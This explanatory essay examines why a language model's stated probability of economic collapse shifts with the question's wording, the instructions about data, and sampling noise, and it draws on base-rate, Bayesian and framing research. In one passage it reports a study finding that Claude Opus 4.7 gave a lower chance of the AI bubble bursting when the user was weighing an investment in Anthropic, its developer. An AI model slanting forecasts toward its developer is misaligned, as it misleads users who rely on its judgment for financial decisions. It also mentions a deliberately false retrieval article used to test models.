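# Why a language model's stated probability of an economic collapse depends on the wording of the question and the data it is told to use

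## What a language model's stated probability is

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, and people use it by typing a question and reading the continuation as an answer. When someone asks how likely an event is, such as an economic collapse, the answer usually contains a percentage. That percentage is the model's stated probability.

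One question about the American economy can come in many forms. These four are an illustration, not prompts from an experiment:

- What is the probability that the United States economy will collapse within the next ten years?
- You are the chief risk officer of a large bank. What is the probability that the United States economy will collapse within the next ten years?
- Use only current data. What is the probability that the United States economy will collapse within the next ten years?
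- Ignore your training data. What is the probability that the United States economy will collapse within the next ten years?

The event and the state of the American economy are the same in all four versions. The second changes the framing, which means the wording, answer format, role, story or theory in which a question is presented. The third and fourth tell the model how to treat evidence. If the four answers differ, the difference might reflect something relevant to the economy, the effect of the phrasing, or chance. Telling these apart requires some idea of where the number comes from.

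### How the number comes about

A model's input is a text called the context. It contains the user's question, any earlier conversation and often standing instructions from the company that runs the service. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. An instruction to play a role or to ignore the training data only adds tokens to the context, so it doesn't delete anything that training left in the model.

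The context then passes through the model's weights, the very large set of numbers fixed by training. The weights allow the model to reproduce many facts from its training text, although they contain no labelled table of growth rates. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) call this recall in *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper. They asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, for American economic statistics without giving it internet access. It reproduced quarterly unemployment and consumer price inflation fairly accurately back to the Second World War. It also reproduced the broad business cycle in real GDP growth but missed many of the short swings.

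A language model can recall little or nothing from after its training cutoff, the date after which its training data hold little or no information. Crane and colleagues deliberately asked a model with a 2024 cutoff for values up to 2027. It supplied them, and its written answers showed that it had switched to forecasting. A model can therefore give a remembered figure and a guess about the future in the same format, and a reader cannot tell which it is from the number alone. A question about a coming collapse always concerns the period after the cutoff, so the model can recall only background: how earlier crises went, what debt and unemployment looked like some time ago, and what other people have predicted.

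A model's stated probability may depend a good deal on the opinions people have published. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models, without web access, how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The question was copied word for word from a survey of AI researchers. The middle 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers who answered it ranged from 0% to 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. It is reasonable to suspect the same of answers about economic collapse, since people have published many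 opinions on that too, but Kauk's data cannot confirm it.

Retrieval is the other way facts reach the answer. A search engine or document store fetches outside text and adds it to the prompt, and the model processes it together with the question. The effect of an instruction to use only current data therefore depends on whether the service has a working search tool, because without one the model has no current data to use. Retrieved text can also be false. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) contains instructions for composing articles that strongly support a yes, a no or neither. One of the resulting articles, dated February 2025, falsely reports that the cryptocurrency company Tether had filed for bankruptcy. A model with that article in its context has vivid evidence of financial trouble and may have nothing in its weights to contradict it.

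The last step is sampling. The model uses the context and its weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Many current models write out a long stretch of reasoning before they give a number, so a token drawn early can change the rest of the reasoning. Repeated runs in *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of how stable model reasoning is, show that the same model can follow different reasoning paths to different answers on the same task.

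Identical prompts can therefore give different numbers. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the draw. Crane and colleagues found that lowering it to zero barely reduced the variation in the numbers, although many users assume that it removes chance altogether. When they asked for the same quarter's GDP growth several times, the estimates had an average standard deviation of 0.79 at the default temperature of one and 0.76 at zero. The setting did affect the prose, since the first 50 characters of two answers matched 42% of the time at zero and 22% at one. The model they tested is now old, but they trace the remaining randomness to the design of large models in general, and their advice to average over several runs still applies.

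Kauk measured how much answers to a catastrophe question vary between runs by asking every model five times at each setting. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between models and settings, was 0.54 for a single run and 0.85 for the mean of five. Nearly half of the variation in single answers therefore came from rerunning the question. Given the spread between models, this implies that answers typically shifted by roughly four percentage points from run to run, while the average answer was 10%. Random sampling does not account for all of this shift, because Kauk shuffled the order of four multiple-choice causes in each call, and some models ran on the servers of more than one provider.

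*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports a more reassuring figure. A model made three forecasts from the same input for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance was between responses rather than between repeated calls. The two results are compatible because both are ratios that look good when the cases differ a lot from one another. Someone asking one question about one economy needs to know the spread of repeated answers to each wording, in percentage points, before interpreting a gap between two wordings.

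### Two kinds of probability in one model

Since the model computes probabilities for its next tokens anyway, it is tempting to skip the written percentage and read off those. One could ask "Will the economy collapse?" and look up the probability of the token "yes". Sicilia, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?*, studied both methods on conversations, many of them negotiations, in which the task was to predict how the exchange would end. They call the probability of "yes" an implicit forecast. A direct forecast is a percentage that the model writes in its answer and that a small program then extracts. (In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), the glossary likewise lists a probability printed as generated text as a separate channel.)

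The two methods can give very different probabilities, so their results can't be treated as the same quantity. Sicilia and colleagues trained one version of a small Llama 2 model for each method and showed both versions the same online argument. The implicit forecast of a personal attack was 27%, and the direct forecast was 66%. An attack did follow, but a single case doesn't show which method is more accurate.

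*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a biased coin to explain why the probability a model assigns to a token can differ from the probability of the event that token describes. Suppose a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and a model has to complete a sentence about how it landed. A model that has learned to imitate text will favour "heads" as strongly as the text does, and models lean towards "heads" even when the prompt describes a fair coin. If later training has rewarded the model for correct answers, the best guess is always "heads", so a perfectly trained model would assign that token a probability of 100%. Neither figure is the coin's 60%, and to get that, one has to ask the model to state the probability in its answer.

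By Wagner and Abend's argument, the token probability of "yes" to a question about a collapse mixes up how often people write about collapses, which answer training rewarded, and how likely the collapse is. A model rewarded for being right should nearly always answer "no" at any risk below one half. The written percentage is at least meant to express how likely the collapse is. Their paper is a position paper, though, and its case for the written percentage concerns what the number means, not how accurate it is.

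The digits in a stated probability are also tokens. A model that writes "10%" on every run has put nearly all of its token probability on those characters. This consistency shows only that the model is very likely to write "10%" after that prompt, and isn't evidence of confidence about the economy.

### Why a collapse forecast is hard to test

The obvious way to judge stated probabilities is to check how often the events happen. This works fairly well for most events, if there are enough of them. For example, one could collect every occasion on which a model stated 10% and check whether the event followed about one time in ten. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration.

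*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) criticises several studies of model forecasting for scoring predictions only as right or wrong, as if a future event were like the question of whether a picture contains a cat. The objection is decisive for rare events, because this scoring cannot distinguish a forecast of 2% from one of 10%. Both amount to "probably no collapse", so both count as right in every year without a collapse and wrong in every year with one.

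Forecasters mostly use the Brier score instead, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, and the sum runs over N forecasts. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always states 50% gets 0.25. The score rewards honesty, because misstating the probability makes the score worse on average. If the true chance is q, the expected score is q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² when p equals q, and it grows by (p − q)² when p differs.

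For a collapse, the trouble is the "on average". Take two wordings of a question, one of which leads a model to state a 2% chance of collapse per year and the other 10%. Assume for simplicity that the risk is constant and that the years are independent. The chance of ten years without a collapse is then

- 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, if the first number is right;
- 0.90¹⁰, or about 35%, if the second is right.

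Suppose ten years pass without a collapse. The probability of that is about 82% if the yearly probability of a collapse is 2%, and about 35% if it is 10%. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other, is about 2.3 to 1 in favour of 2%. Someone who began with no preference between the two estimates should now be about 70% confident in the lower one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 35 years without a collapse. A quiet decade is therefore weak evidence for choosing between the estimates, even though one is five times the other. Over ten years, they correspond to collapse probabilities of about 18% and 65%, which most people would regard as opposite views of the world.

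The Brier score, on which lower is better, does not make the test reliable. In a year without a collapse, the 2% forecast scores 0.0004 and the 10% forecast scores 0.01, so the 2% forecast gains about 0.01. In a year with a collapse, they score 0.96 and 0.81, so the 10% forecast gains 0.15. One collapse in a decade would therefore give the 10% forecast the better total, even if the true risk had been 2% every year and the country had been unlucky.

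Pooling many countries gives more cases, but severe slumps spread across borders, so forty economies in one global crisis are far from forty independent trials. Testing a model on past crises is unreliable because it may have read how they ended, and the model will be out of service long before a ten-year question resolves. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of models as stand-ins for panels of risk experts, distinguishes forecasts that can eventually be checked against an outcome from estimates that cannot. A collapse forecast can be checked in principle, but in practice one has to judge it by indirect signs, such as whether it changes when relevant evidence changes and stays the same when nothing relevant does.

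### What nobody seems to have tried

A direct experiment would start with one precisely worded collapse question, vary the phrasing and the instructions about data independently, and run every combination many times. It would cost little, but I have found no published controlled experiment of this kind.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked six models for the chance that the "AI bubble" will burst within five years. They worded the question plainly, formally and casually, and asked each wording both on its own and after a remark that the user was thinking of investing in one of six AI companies. They collected 1,000 answers to each version, so sampling error is small. Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance 6.5 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was one of the others. This is good evidence that a detail with no obvious bearing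 on the event can shift a stated probability about the economy. But a bubble bursting is a much milder and more familiar event than an economic collapse, and no version of the prompt told the model which data to use.

Soleimani (2025), in *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, varied both the wording of the prompt and the data the models were given. He crossed 30 prompt variants with retrieval on or off and news headlines on or off, for each of the G7 countries. The choice of prompt accounted for more of the variation than anything else, while retrieval and news mattered only where the prompt left the size of the shock open. However, the models were told to describe a severe recession, with figures for growth, inflation and interest rates, so the study measured how severe the imagined recession was and did not ask the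 models how likely it was.

The evidence on collapse itself is mostly anecdotal. Windows Central's *ChatGPT downplays AI's threat to humanity*, an article about a chart ChatGPT drew of the likely causes of civilisation's end by 2150, quotes a Reddit user who tried the question too. The original chart gave climate change 37%, and the user's gave it about 15%. The user attributed the gap to small differences in the prompt, although by the same account the question was the same. Because each figure comes from a single answer, sampling could explain the whole gap, as could a different version of the model.

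## When a different question deserves a different answer

The same model can give two different answers without making a mistake. A probability is for an event over some period, given some evidence, and changing any of these may change the number, sometimes enormously. If only the wording changes, the number should stay the same, apart from sampling noise. Unwarranted sensitivity is a change in the stated probability when neither the event (including its period) nor the evidence has changed.

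The rule is hard to apply because "collapse" can refer to different events, and a person's choice of words can itself be evidence.

### Events that people might call a collapse

A recession is the mildest event that "economic collapse" could mean. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, dates American recessions. Its *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* lists 34 since 1857, twelve of which began in 1948 or later. The last ended in April 2020, which was still the most recent trough listed in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* in January 2026. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened per year or per case. Twelve starts in the 78 years from 1948 to 2025 give a base rate of about 15% a year, while counting from 1857 gives 20%. The base rate therefore depends on where the count begins, even for a well-documented event.

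A systemic banking crisis is a different kind of event. Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, require significant distress in the banking system, such as runs or large losses, together with a significant response from the government. The response is significant if it includes at least three of six measures:

- deposit freezes or bank holidays;
- significant nationalisations;
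- restructuring costs of at least 3% of GDP;
- liquidity support of at least 5% of deposits and liabilities to non-residents;
- significant guarantees;
- asset purchases of at least 5% of GDP.

Extreme losses can qualify on their own. The bank failures of 2023 don't count, despite weeks of heavy news coverage. Credit Suisse held 14.2% of Swiss banking assets when it failed, but the emergency liquidity came to 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities. That was too little to count as a qualifying measure, and one measure would not have been enough anyway.

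Laeven and Valencia count 164 banking crises from 1970 to 2025, including borderline cases. If their database covers between 150 and 200 countries, the average country had a 1.5% to 2% chance of entering one in a given year.

Economists who study rare disasters look for large falls in output or spending, whatever the cause. In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, Barro and Ursúa (2008) counted every cumulative fall of at least 10% in real GDP or consumer spending per head, measured from peak to trough. They found 152 such falls in GDP across 36 countries. On average, GDP per head fell by 21% over three and a half years. They divided the 152 disasters by the 4,123 years in which a country was not already in one to get a yearly probability of 3.7%. The rate was 2.9% in the rich countries of the OECD and 5.1% elsewhere. Excluding disasters in countries at war lowers the overall rate to 2.6%.

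The rate drops quickly as the threshold rises. Barro's 2006 count gave 1.7% a year for a threshold of 15%, and the newer data give 1.9%. For falls of at least 20% the rate is 1.2%, for 30% it is 0.5%, and for 40% it is 0.3%, based on only 14 cases. NBER's *Macroeconomic Crises Since 1870* (2008), a short digest of the same research, reports that American GDP per head fell 29% between 1929 and 1933, so the Great Depression in the United States would narrowly miss a threshold of 30%.

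The digest also wrongly describes a disaster as a fall of more than 10% "in a year", although the study counts falls that build up over several years. A model that learned the probability from the digest could apply it to one-year falls of that size, which are much rarer. The answer also depends on the measure. During the two world wars, British GDP rose while consumer spending fell sharply, so questions about output and spending would get opposite answers for the same years.

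A disaster in this sense need not last. Barro, Steinsson and Ursúa, in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, estimate that countries later regain roughly half of the lost consumption. To correct informally for recovery, Barro and Ursúa smoothed the series and then counted only falls of 10% in the trend, which left 70 GDP disasters and a rate of 1.7% a year.

Some people who ask about a collapse probably mean something worse, in which trade, money and government permanently stop working. None of these sources gives a base rate for that. If such a collapse always involves a fall of at least 40%, then its base rate is at most 0.3% a year. That limit is uncertain because statistics tend to be missing for the worst crises, and Barro and Ursúa had to leave out several countries for that reason.

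| Event | Cases | Probability per year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US recession (NBER) | 12 since 1948 | 15% | 57% |
| GDP per head falls by 10% or more (Barro and Ursúa) | 152 | 3.7% | 17% |
| Systemic banking crisis (Laeven and Valencia) | 164 | 1.5–2%, for 150–200 countries | 7–10% |
| Trend of GDP per head falls by 10% or more (Barro and Ursúa) | 70 | 1.7% | 8% |
| GDP per head falls by 20% or more (Barro and Ursúa) | 54 | 1.2% | 6% |
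| GDP per head falls by 40% or more (Barro and Ursúa) | 14 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

(The last column assumes a constant risk and independent years.)

The yearly figures differ by a factor of about fifty from top to bottom. A model asked about "economic collapse" can give a number anywhere in this range without being wrong about history, because the question could refer to any of the rows. The rest of the prompt might well affect which row the model uses. A banker's role could suggest a banking crisis, a mention of the end of civilisation could suggest the bottom row, and the model could use different rows in different runs. If the model doesn't state its definition, a reader can't tell whether its answer changed because it revised its estimate or because it was estimating a different event.

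The phrase "an economic collapse" also leaves the country unspecified. If each of 36 countries had an independent 3.7% chance of entering a disaster in a given year, the probability that at least one would do so would be about 74%. The true figure is lower because disasters often hit several countries at once, but it is still far above 3.7%.

A more precise question might ask for the probability that American real GDP per person will be at least 10% below its 2026 level at some point between January 2027 and December 2031. If two prompts both contain that question and the answers still differ, the vagueness of "collapse" can't explain the difference.

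### How the horizon changes the number

Suppose the risk of a collapse is p in every year and the years are independent. The probability of at least one collapse within n years is then

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 3% and n at 5, the formula gives 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14.1%. Simple multiplication gives 15%, which is close enough for most purposes, but the error grows with the number of years. Over thirty years the formula gives 60% and multiplication gives 90%, and by year 34 multiplication has passed 100%. The calculation also works in reverse, so a stated probability of 10% over ten years corresponds to about 1.05% a year. Answers of 3% for next year and 14% for the next five years are therefore consistent with the same annual risk. An answer of 3% for both periods would imply that all the risk falls in the first year.

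That last answer could be right, because the risk may change over time. Barro and Ursúa assume a constant probability to get their estimate, but in their data for OECD countries, the standard deviation of annual GDP growth averaged 8.8 percentage points from 1914 to 1947 and 2.8 points after that. Laeven and Valencia also find that banking crises come in waves.

Uncertainty about the risk also matters. Suppose the annual risk is constant but equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The probability of a collapse in the first year is still 3%. Over five years it is 13.8%, almost the same as with a known 3% risk, but over thirty years it is 52% instead of 60%, because each year without a collapse makes the lower risk more likely. The formula is therefore a good check over short horizons but becomes rough over long ones.

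Small, easily missed changes in wording can change the timing a question refers to. In Barro and Ursúa's data, the base rate for "Will a disaster begin this year?" is 3.7%, while the base rate for "Will the country be in a disaster this year?" is 11% (530 of 4,653 country-years). "In five years" is also ambiguous, since it can mean at any time within the next five years or five years from now.

### How evidence changes the number

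New evidence should move the number by an amount that depends on how well the evidence separates a world with a coming collapse from a world without one. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a collapse is coming, divided by its probability if no collapse is coming. A prior probability of 3% is odds of 3 to 97, or about 0.031. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the odds to about 0.155, which is a probability of 0.155/1.155, or 13.4%.

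The rule can also be used in reverse to judge any shift in a model's answer. If a change in the prompt moves the answer from 3% to 10%, it has had the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.6. One can then ask whether anything in the new prompt is evidence that strong. A report of a run on the largest banks might be. A sentence telling the model that it is a chief risk officer gives no information about the economy, so its likelihood ratio should be about 1.

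Real likelihood ratios are harder to find than this suggests. The American Prospect quotes the abstract of a paper in which Barro matched 195 stock-market crashes with 84 depressions (again falls of 10% or more) in 25 countries. The two coincided in 58 cases, so a crash accompanied 69% of the depressions, but a depression accompanied only 30% of the crashes. These percentages are easy to confuse, and a model or person that mistakes the first for the second will greatly overestimate the probability of a depression when a crash occurs.

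Neither percentage is a likelihood ratio, which also depends on how often crashes happen without a depression. That frequency depends on the length of the windows used to count them. Suppose, for illustration, that each country has a century of data, divided into five-year windows with at most one crash and one depression in each. Of the 500 windows, 416 have no depression, and 137 of those, or 33%, have a crash. The likelihood ratio is 69% divided by 33%, or about 2.1, and a crash raises the probability of a depression from 17% to 30%. With one-year windows, the same events give a likelihood ratio of about 12 and a rise from 3.4% to 30%. The strength of a piece of evidence therefore depends on the event and the horizon in the question, so a likelihood ratio calculated for one question may not apply to another.

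An estimate below 30% can also be reasonable. Barro himself put the probability of a depression at 20% in a newspaper article. War was involved in 45% of the matched cases, which is a good reason for a lower estimate in peacetime.

A probability depends on what one takes as given, so "How likely is a collapse, judging only by these unemployment figures?" is a different question from "How likely is a collapse?" and can deserve a different answer. An instruction to ignore some evidence may also justify a different number, but only if the model can actually set that evidence aside, which has to be tested.

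### What the answers must have in common

Probability theory restricts which answers can be given together, but it cannot determine whether 3% is the right one. A set of probabilities that obeys these restrictions is called coherent. The restrictions for a fixed event and fixed evidence are as follows.

- An event and its negation sum to one. If a collapse has a probability of 3%, no collapse has 97%.
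- A longer horizon is never less probable. A collapse by 2036 must be at least as likely as a collapse by 2031, because the first includes the second.
- A narrower event is never more probable. A collapse that begins with a banking crisis cannot be likelier than a collapse from any cause, and a 40% fall cannot be likelier than a 10% fall.
- Conditional answers must average out to the overall answer, with each condition weighted by its own probability. Suppose a model gives a 5% chance of a stock-market crash, a 30% chance of a depression if there is a crash and a 1% chance if there is none. Its overall figure for a depression should be 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 2.5%.

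The narrower-event condition is easy to misapply, because one event can sound like a more severe version of another without being a subset of it. A country can have a banking crisis without a 10% fall in GDP, or the fall without the crisis, so either may be more probable. The condition is also easy to violate when a scenario is vivid, because added detail can make the scenario seem more believable but cannot make it more probable.

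A model's answers can be coherent and still be badly wrong. A model that answered 40% to the collapse question and 60% to its negation would pass the first condition, but its forecast for next year would be absurd. Failing is more informative than passing, because it shows that at least one answer is wrong before anyone knows whether the economy will collapse. Researchers have run such checks on language models. The conditions apply to averages over repeated runs, because individual answers can violate them by chance.

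### When the wording is itself evidence

Some researchers dispute the rule that equivalent wordings deserve the same answer. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, point out that two descriptions can be logically equivalent, meaning each is true whenever the other is, without being information equivalent. They are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

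*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a four-ounce measuring cup with two ounces of water. The cup is both half full and half empty, but people are more likely to call it half empty if it was full before, so a listener who hears "half empty" learns something about the cup's past. Likewise, a doctor who mentions an 85% survival rate rather than a 15% mortality rate may be signalling that the treatment does better than the alternatives.

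To test how speakers choose their wording, Sher and McKenzie gave people a description of either an impressive or an unimpressive research team and asked them to report its record to a manager. People were more likely to report the number of successes rather than failures when the team was impressive. A manager who thinks better of a team when its record is given as successes is therefore responding to real information about the team.

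It is less settled whether people respond to framing because they infer something about the speaker. Leong (2017) contrasts this explanation with accounts that involve no such inference, in which "lean" makes ground beef sound good or brings favourable facts to mind first. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the rival reading, in which "75% lean" implies that beef is usually less lean than that.

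*From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six preregistered experiments, with 1,211 participants, that made the speaker's choice of words less informative. The framing effect shrank consistently when speaker and listener were competitors, as it should if listeners infer the speaker's motives. But it shrank only sometimes when the speaker had little freedom to choose the wording. Inference alone doesn't easily explain this, because a speaker with little choice of words reveals little by using them. Inference probably explains some of the effect in people, and habit or association some of the rest. The experiments didn't study language models, but a model trained on human writing could have picked up either.

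Still, the argument applies to a collapse question in principle, though it can justify only a limited shift in the probability. Suppose people are 1.5 times as likely to write "collapse" instead of "serious downturn" when a collapse is coming than when one isn't. The word then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise a probability of 3% to 4.4%. To justify a rise to 13.4%, people would have to be five times as likely to choose the word before a collapse, which would make the public remarkably good at forecasting.

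Giving a different answer to a differently worded question is most plausible when the user has information that the model lacks. If a user writes in alarm about the banks to a model without a search tool, the alarm may reflect a bank failure that happened last week, and it is sensible for the model to raise its probability a little. Once the model has the same news in its context, the user's alarm adds almost no further evidence.

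A question's wording can be evidence of what the asker knows, which slightly loosens coherence conditions such as the requirement that the probabilities of collapse and no collapse sum to 100%. Someone who asks whether the economy will collapse may know different things from someone who asks whether it will avoid a collapse. The two answers then rest on different evidence, so they could sum to 101% without a mistake. This defence doesn't apply when one person asks both questions in the same prompt.

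A different wording doesn't justify a different answer when a researcher assigns the wordings at random, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, because the wording then reveals nothing about the economy. If the average answers differ, at least one of them must be wrong. Responding to the wording may be a reasonable habit in ordinary conversation, which would help explain the error, but someone who needs an estimate still gets one that depends on chance. The same problem arises when a user tries several phrasings in one afternoon, since the user knows no more about the economy on the fourth attempt than on the first.

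McKenzie and colleagues add a further requirement. Besides the choice of words revealing something, the circumstances that lead speakers to choose those words must justify the particular response that listeners make. To their knowledge, nobody has shown this for the classic problems in which people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. For a collapse question, showing this would take evidence that people use the more dramatic word more often before collapses than before quiet years.

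Betley and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 gave a lower chance of the AI bubble bursting when the user was considering Anthropic. Leakage would justify this only if interest in Anthropic, rather than in another AI company, were good evidence that the bubble will last, and it is hard to see why it would be.

McKenzie and colleagues also defend framing effects on the grounds that people's preferences are often too imprecise to single out one best option. Beliefs could be similarly imprecise. If the evidence supports anything between 2% and 6%, a model that writes 3% under one wording and 5% under another hasn't clearly made an error either time. But an honest answer would then give the whole range, which a single figure hides. The defence also applies only within that range, so it cannot justify a jump from 3% to 13% unless the evidence is so weak that it supports both numbers.

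## Experiments on the wording of the question

Long before anyone asked language models for probabilities, psychologists had shown that the wording of a question changes the probabilities people give. Two of these effects could plausibly arise in a question about economic collapse. One comes from how much detail the question gives about the event, and the other from the form in which it asks for the answer.

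### How wording changes people's answers

According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. A description has more or less support, depending on how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis A, as opposed to an alternative B, is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

where s stands for support. Listing the ways in which an event could happen, which psychologists call unpacking, usually raises its support. People give a higher probability to death from heart disease, cancer or other natural causes than to death from natural causes, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

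Suppose "economic collapse" has a support of 3 and "no collapse" has 97, which gives a judged probability of 3%. If the question then mentions a banking panic, a default on government debt, a war, a pandemic or any other cause, and the support for collapse rises to 6, the judged probability becomes 6/103, or 5.8%, although the event is the same. Unpacking "no collapse" into a list of ways the economy might avoid one should lower the judged probability. When people judge each cause of an event separately, their answers tend to add up to more than their answer for the event as a whole, which is known as subadditivity.

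Tversky and Koehler tested whether people take the list as a hint from the researcher, which would be information leakage. They told people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. A phone number gives no hint about families, yet the percentages for the different digits still summed to more than 100%.

Under the formula, P(A, B) and P(B, A) always sum to one, so answers of 5.8% for a collapse and 94.2% for no collapse pass a coherence check, even though the list of causes nearly doubled the stated probability of a collapse. People's answers do not always fit the formula. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report sums both above and below 100% even when there are only two possibilities.

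Craig Fox and his co-authors studied a related effect called partition dependence. People seem to start by spreading the probability evenly over the options listed, and then adjust too little for what they know. The starting point for collapse is 50% if the options are "collapse" and "no collapse", and 20% if they are boom, steady growth, stagnation, recession and collapse. Someone whose knowledge supports 3%, and who moves 90% of the way there, would answer 7.7% with the first list and 4.7% with the second.

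The answer format can greatly change the probability people give. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, asked members of the public how likely humanity is to go extinct by 2100. In a follow-up survey, it asked for the risk as a 1-in-X chance and gave examples for comparison, including a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer was 1 in 15 million, far below what the same group had given before. An answer of 1% would have been 150,000 times as high.

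A plausible explanation is that people answering in percentages think in terms of 1 to 99, so those who consider extinction extremely unlikely write about 1%. The examples of rare events may also have lowered the second set of answers. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated. The lower answer is not obviously better, since few people have reason to think extinction is less likely than a given baby becoming president.

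The problem with answering in whole percentages should be worst for the most severe economic collapses. Falls in GDP per head of 40% or more have a base rate of about 0.3% a year, so someone who answers in whole percentages has to choose between 0% and a number at least three times too high.

### What models do with words, labels and formats

Studies of models don't copy these experiments exactly, but several vary something similar. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares the numbers that models give for probability words with a standard set of human answers. The two sets of numbers match closely over most of the scale. The paper also checks whether the numbers for opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" sum to 100. It likens mismatches to subadditivity but acknowledges that comparing two opposite words is different from unpacking an event.

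Models' numbers for probability words are much less consistent when they are inferred from choices between lotteries. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, offered seven models a choice between two lotteries with the same prize. One gave the chance of winning as a number, and the other gave it only in words. They varied the numerical chance to find the point at which a model picked each lottery half the time, and took that as the model's number for the word. "Likely" came out at 65% for Qwen2.5-32B, 50% for GPT-5 mini and 5% for Qwen2.5-7B. "Possible" came out at 55% for Qwen2.5-32B and about 4% for the other two. The human figures they used for comparison were 80% for "likely" and 60% for "possible".

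These numbers probably don't show what the words mean to a model. Qwen2.5-7B valued "very likely" at 67% and "likely" at 5%, which makes no sense as a pair of definitions. A model that avoids unknown odds would also choose the lottery with known odds even when its chance of winning was very low, whatever it took the word to mean. The studies also used different models, so the format of the question may not explain the whole difference between their results. Still, it is risky to convert a model's statement that a collapse is "possible" into a percentage, because the result may depend on whether the model is asked to translate the word or to bet on it.

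The name of an outcome can matter even when the prompt supplies all the relevant numbers. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) gave models frequency counts for labelled outcomes and asked questions such as which outcome was the most common. Swapping the labels between the counts noticeably changed accuracy, especially for small models. The paper attributes this to models treating a label as part of the language around it instead of as an arbitrary name. "Collapse" is an unusually loaded label, so the finding seems relevant, but the study tested small statistical problems, not forecasts.

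Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured the probabilities that models state. He described everyday situations, such as wet ground and people with umbrellas, and asked how likely a conclusion was before and after adding a sentence that either supported it or counted against it. The main experiments used 15 combinations of model and settings, from small open models to GPT-6.1 Sol, and up to 240 situations.

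The answer format was one of two changes in wording that mattered. Models gave either a single probability or five candidate probabilities with weights, which Jhang averaged. The second format reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in all 15 cases, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. In most cases it also made the answers respond less to the new sentence, by up to 13.7 points. A format that makes a model's answers less extreme can therefore also make them less responsive to evidence, which is a drawback when the evidence is good.

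The other change was to introduce the new sentence with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something learned. In 13 of the 15 cases, models then moved at least two points less in the expected direction, and the largest difference was 8.9 points. Hearsay is weaker evidence, so a smaller reaction is reasonable. But in many of the configurations, the change also led models to move in the wrong direction more often, which giving the evidence less weight cannot explain. Jhang has no figures for how far a sensible person would move, so his data cannot show whether the smaller reactions were the right size.

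He also cites Xiong and colleagues, who found that when models state their confidence in their own answers, the figure is mostly a multiple of 5. If models do the same with rare events, their forecasts of a collapse would mostly be 0%, 5%, 10% and so on. A small change in wording would then usually leave the forecast unchanged, but occasionally double it from 5% to 10%.

Some models, however, show little bias on questions about beliefs. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models from 2023 and 2024 classic psychology questions that had exposed biases in people. On ten questions about beliefs, the large Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rational answer to all ten, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were also mostly rational. On questions about preferences, more advanced models answered more like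 people and less rationally.

These results give good reason not to assume that a current model shares every human bias about probability. However, the questions are famous, and the model's training data may include the correct answers and explanations of why people get them wrong. The results may therefore not apply to questions such as the probability of an economic collapse in the next five years, for which no textbook contains the correct answer.

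### Thirty-eight prompts and a hundred forecasts

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests on actual forecasts. Its first study used four models that are now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The 100 yes-or-no questions came from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and resolved in December 2024, after every model's training cutoff. They covered conflict, weather, elections, economics and other topics. One asked whether a short-term American interest rate average would rise over a week, and another whether the company X would declare bankruptcy that year.

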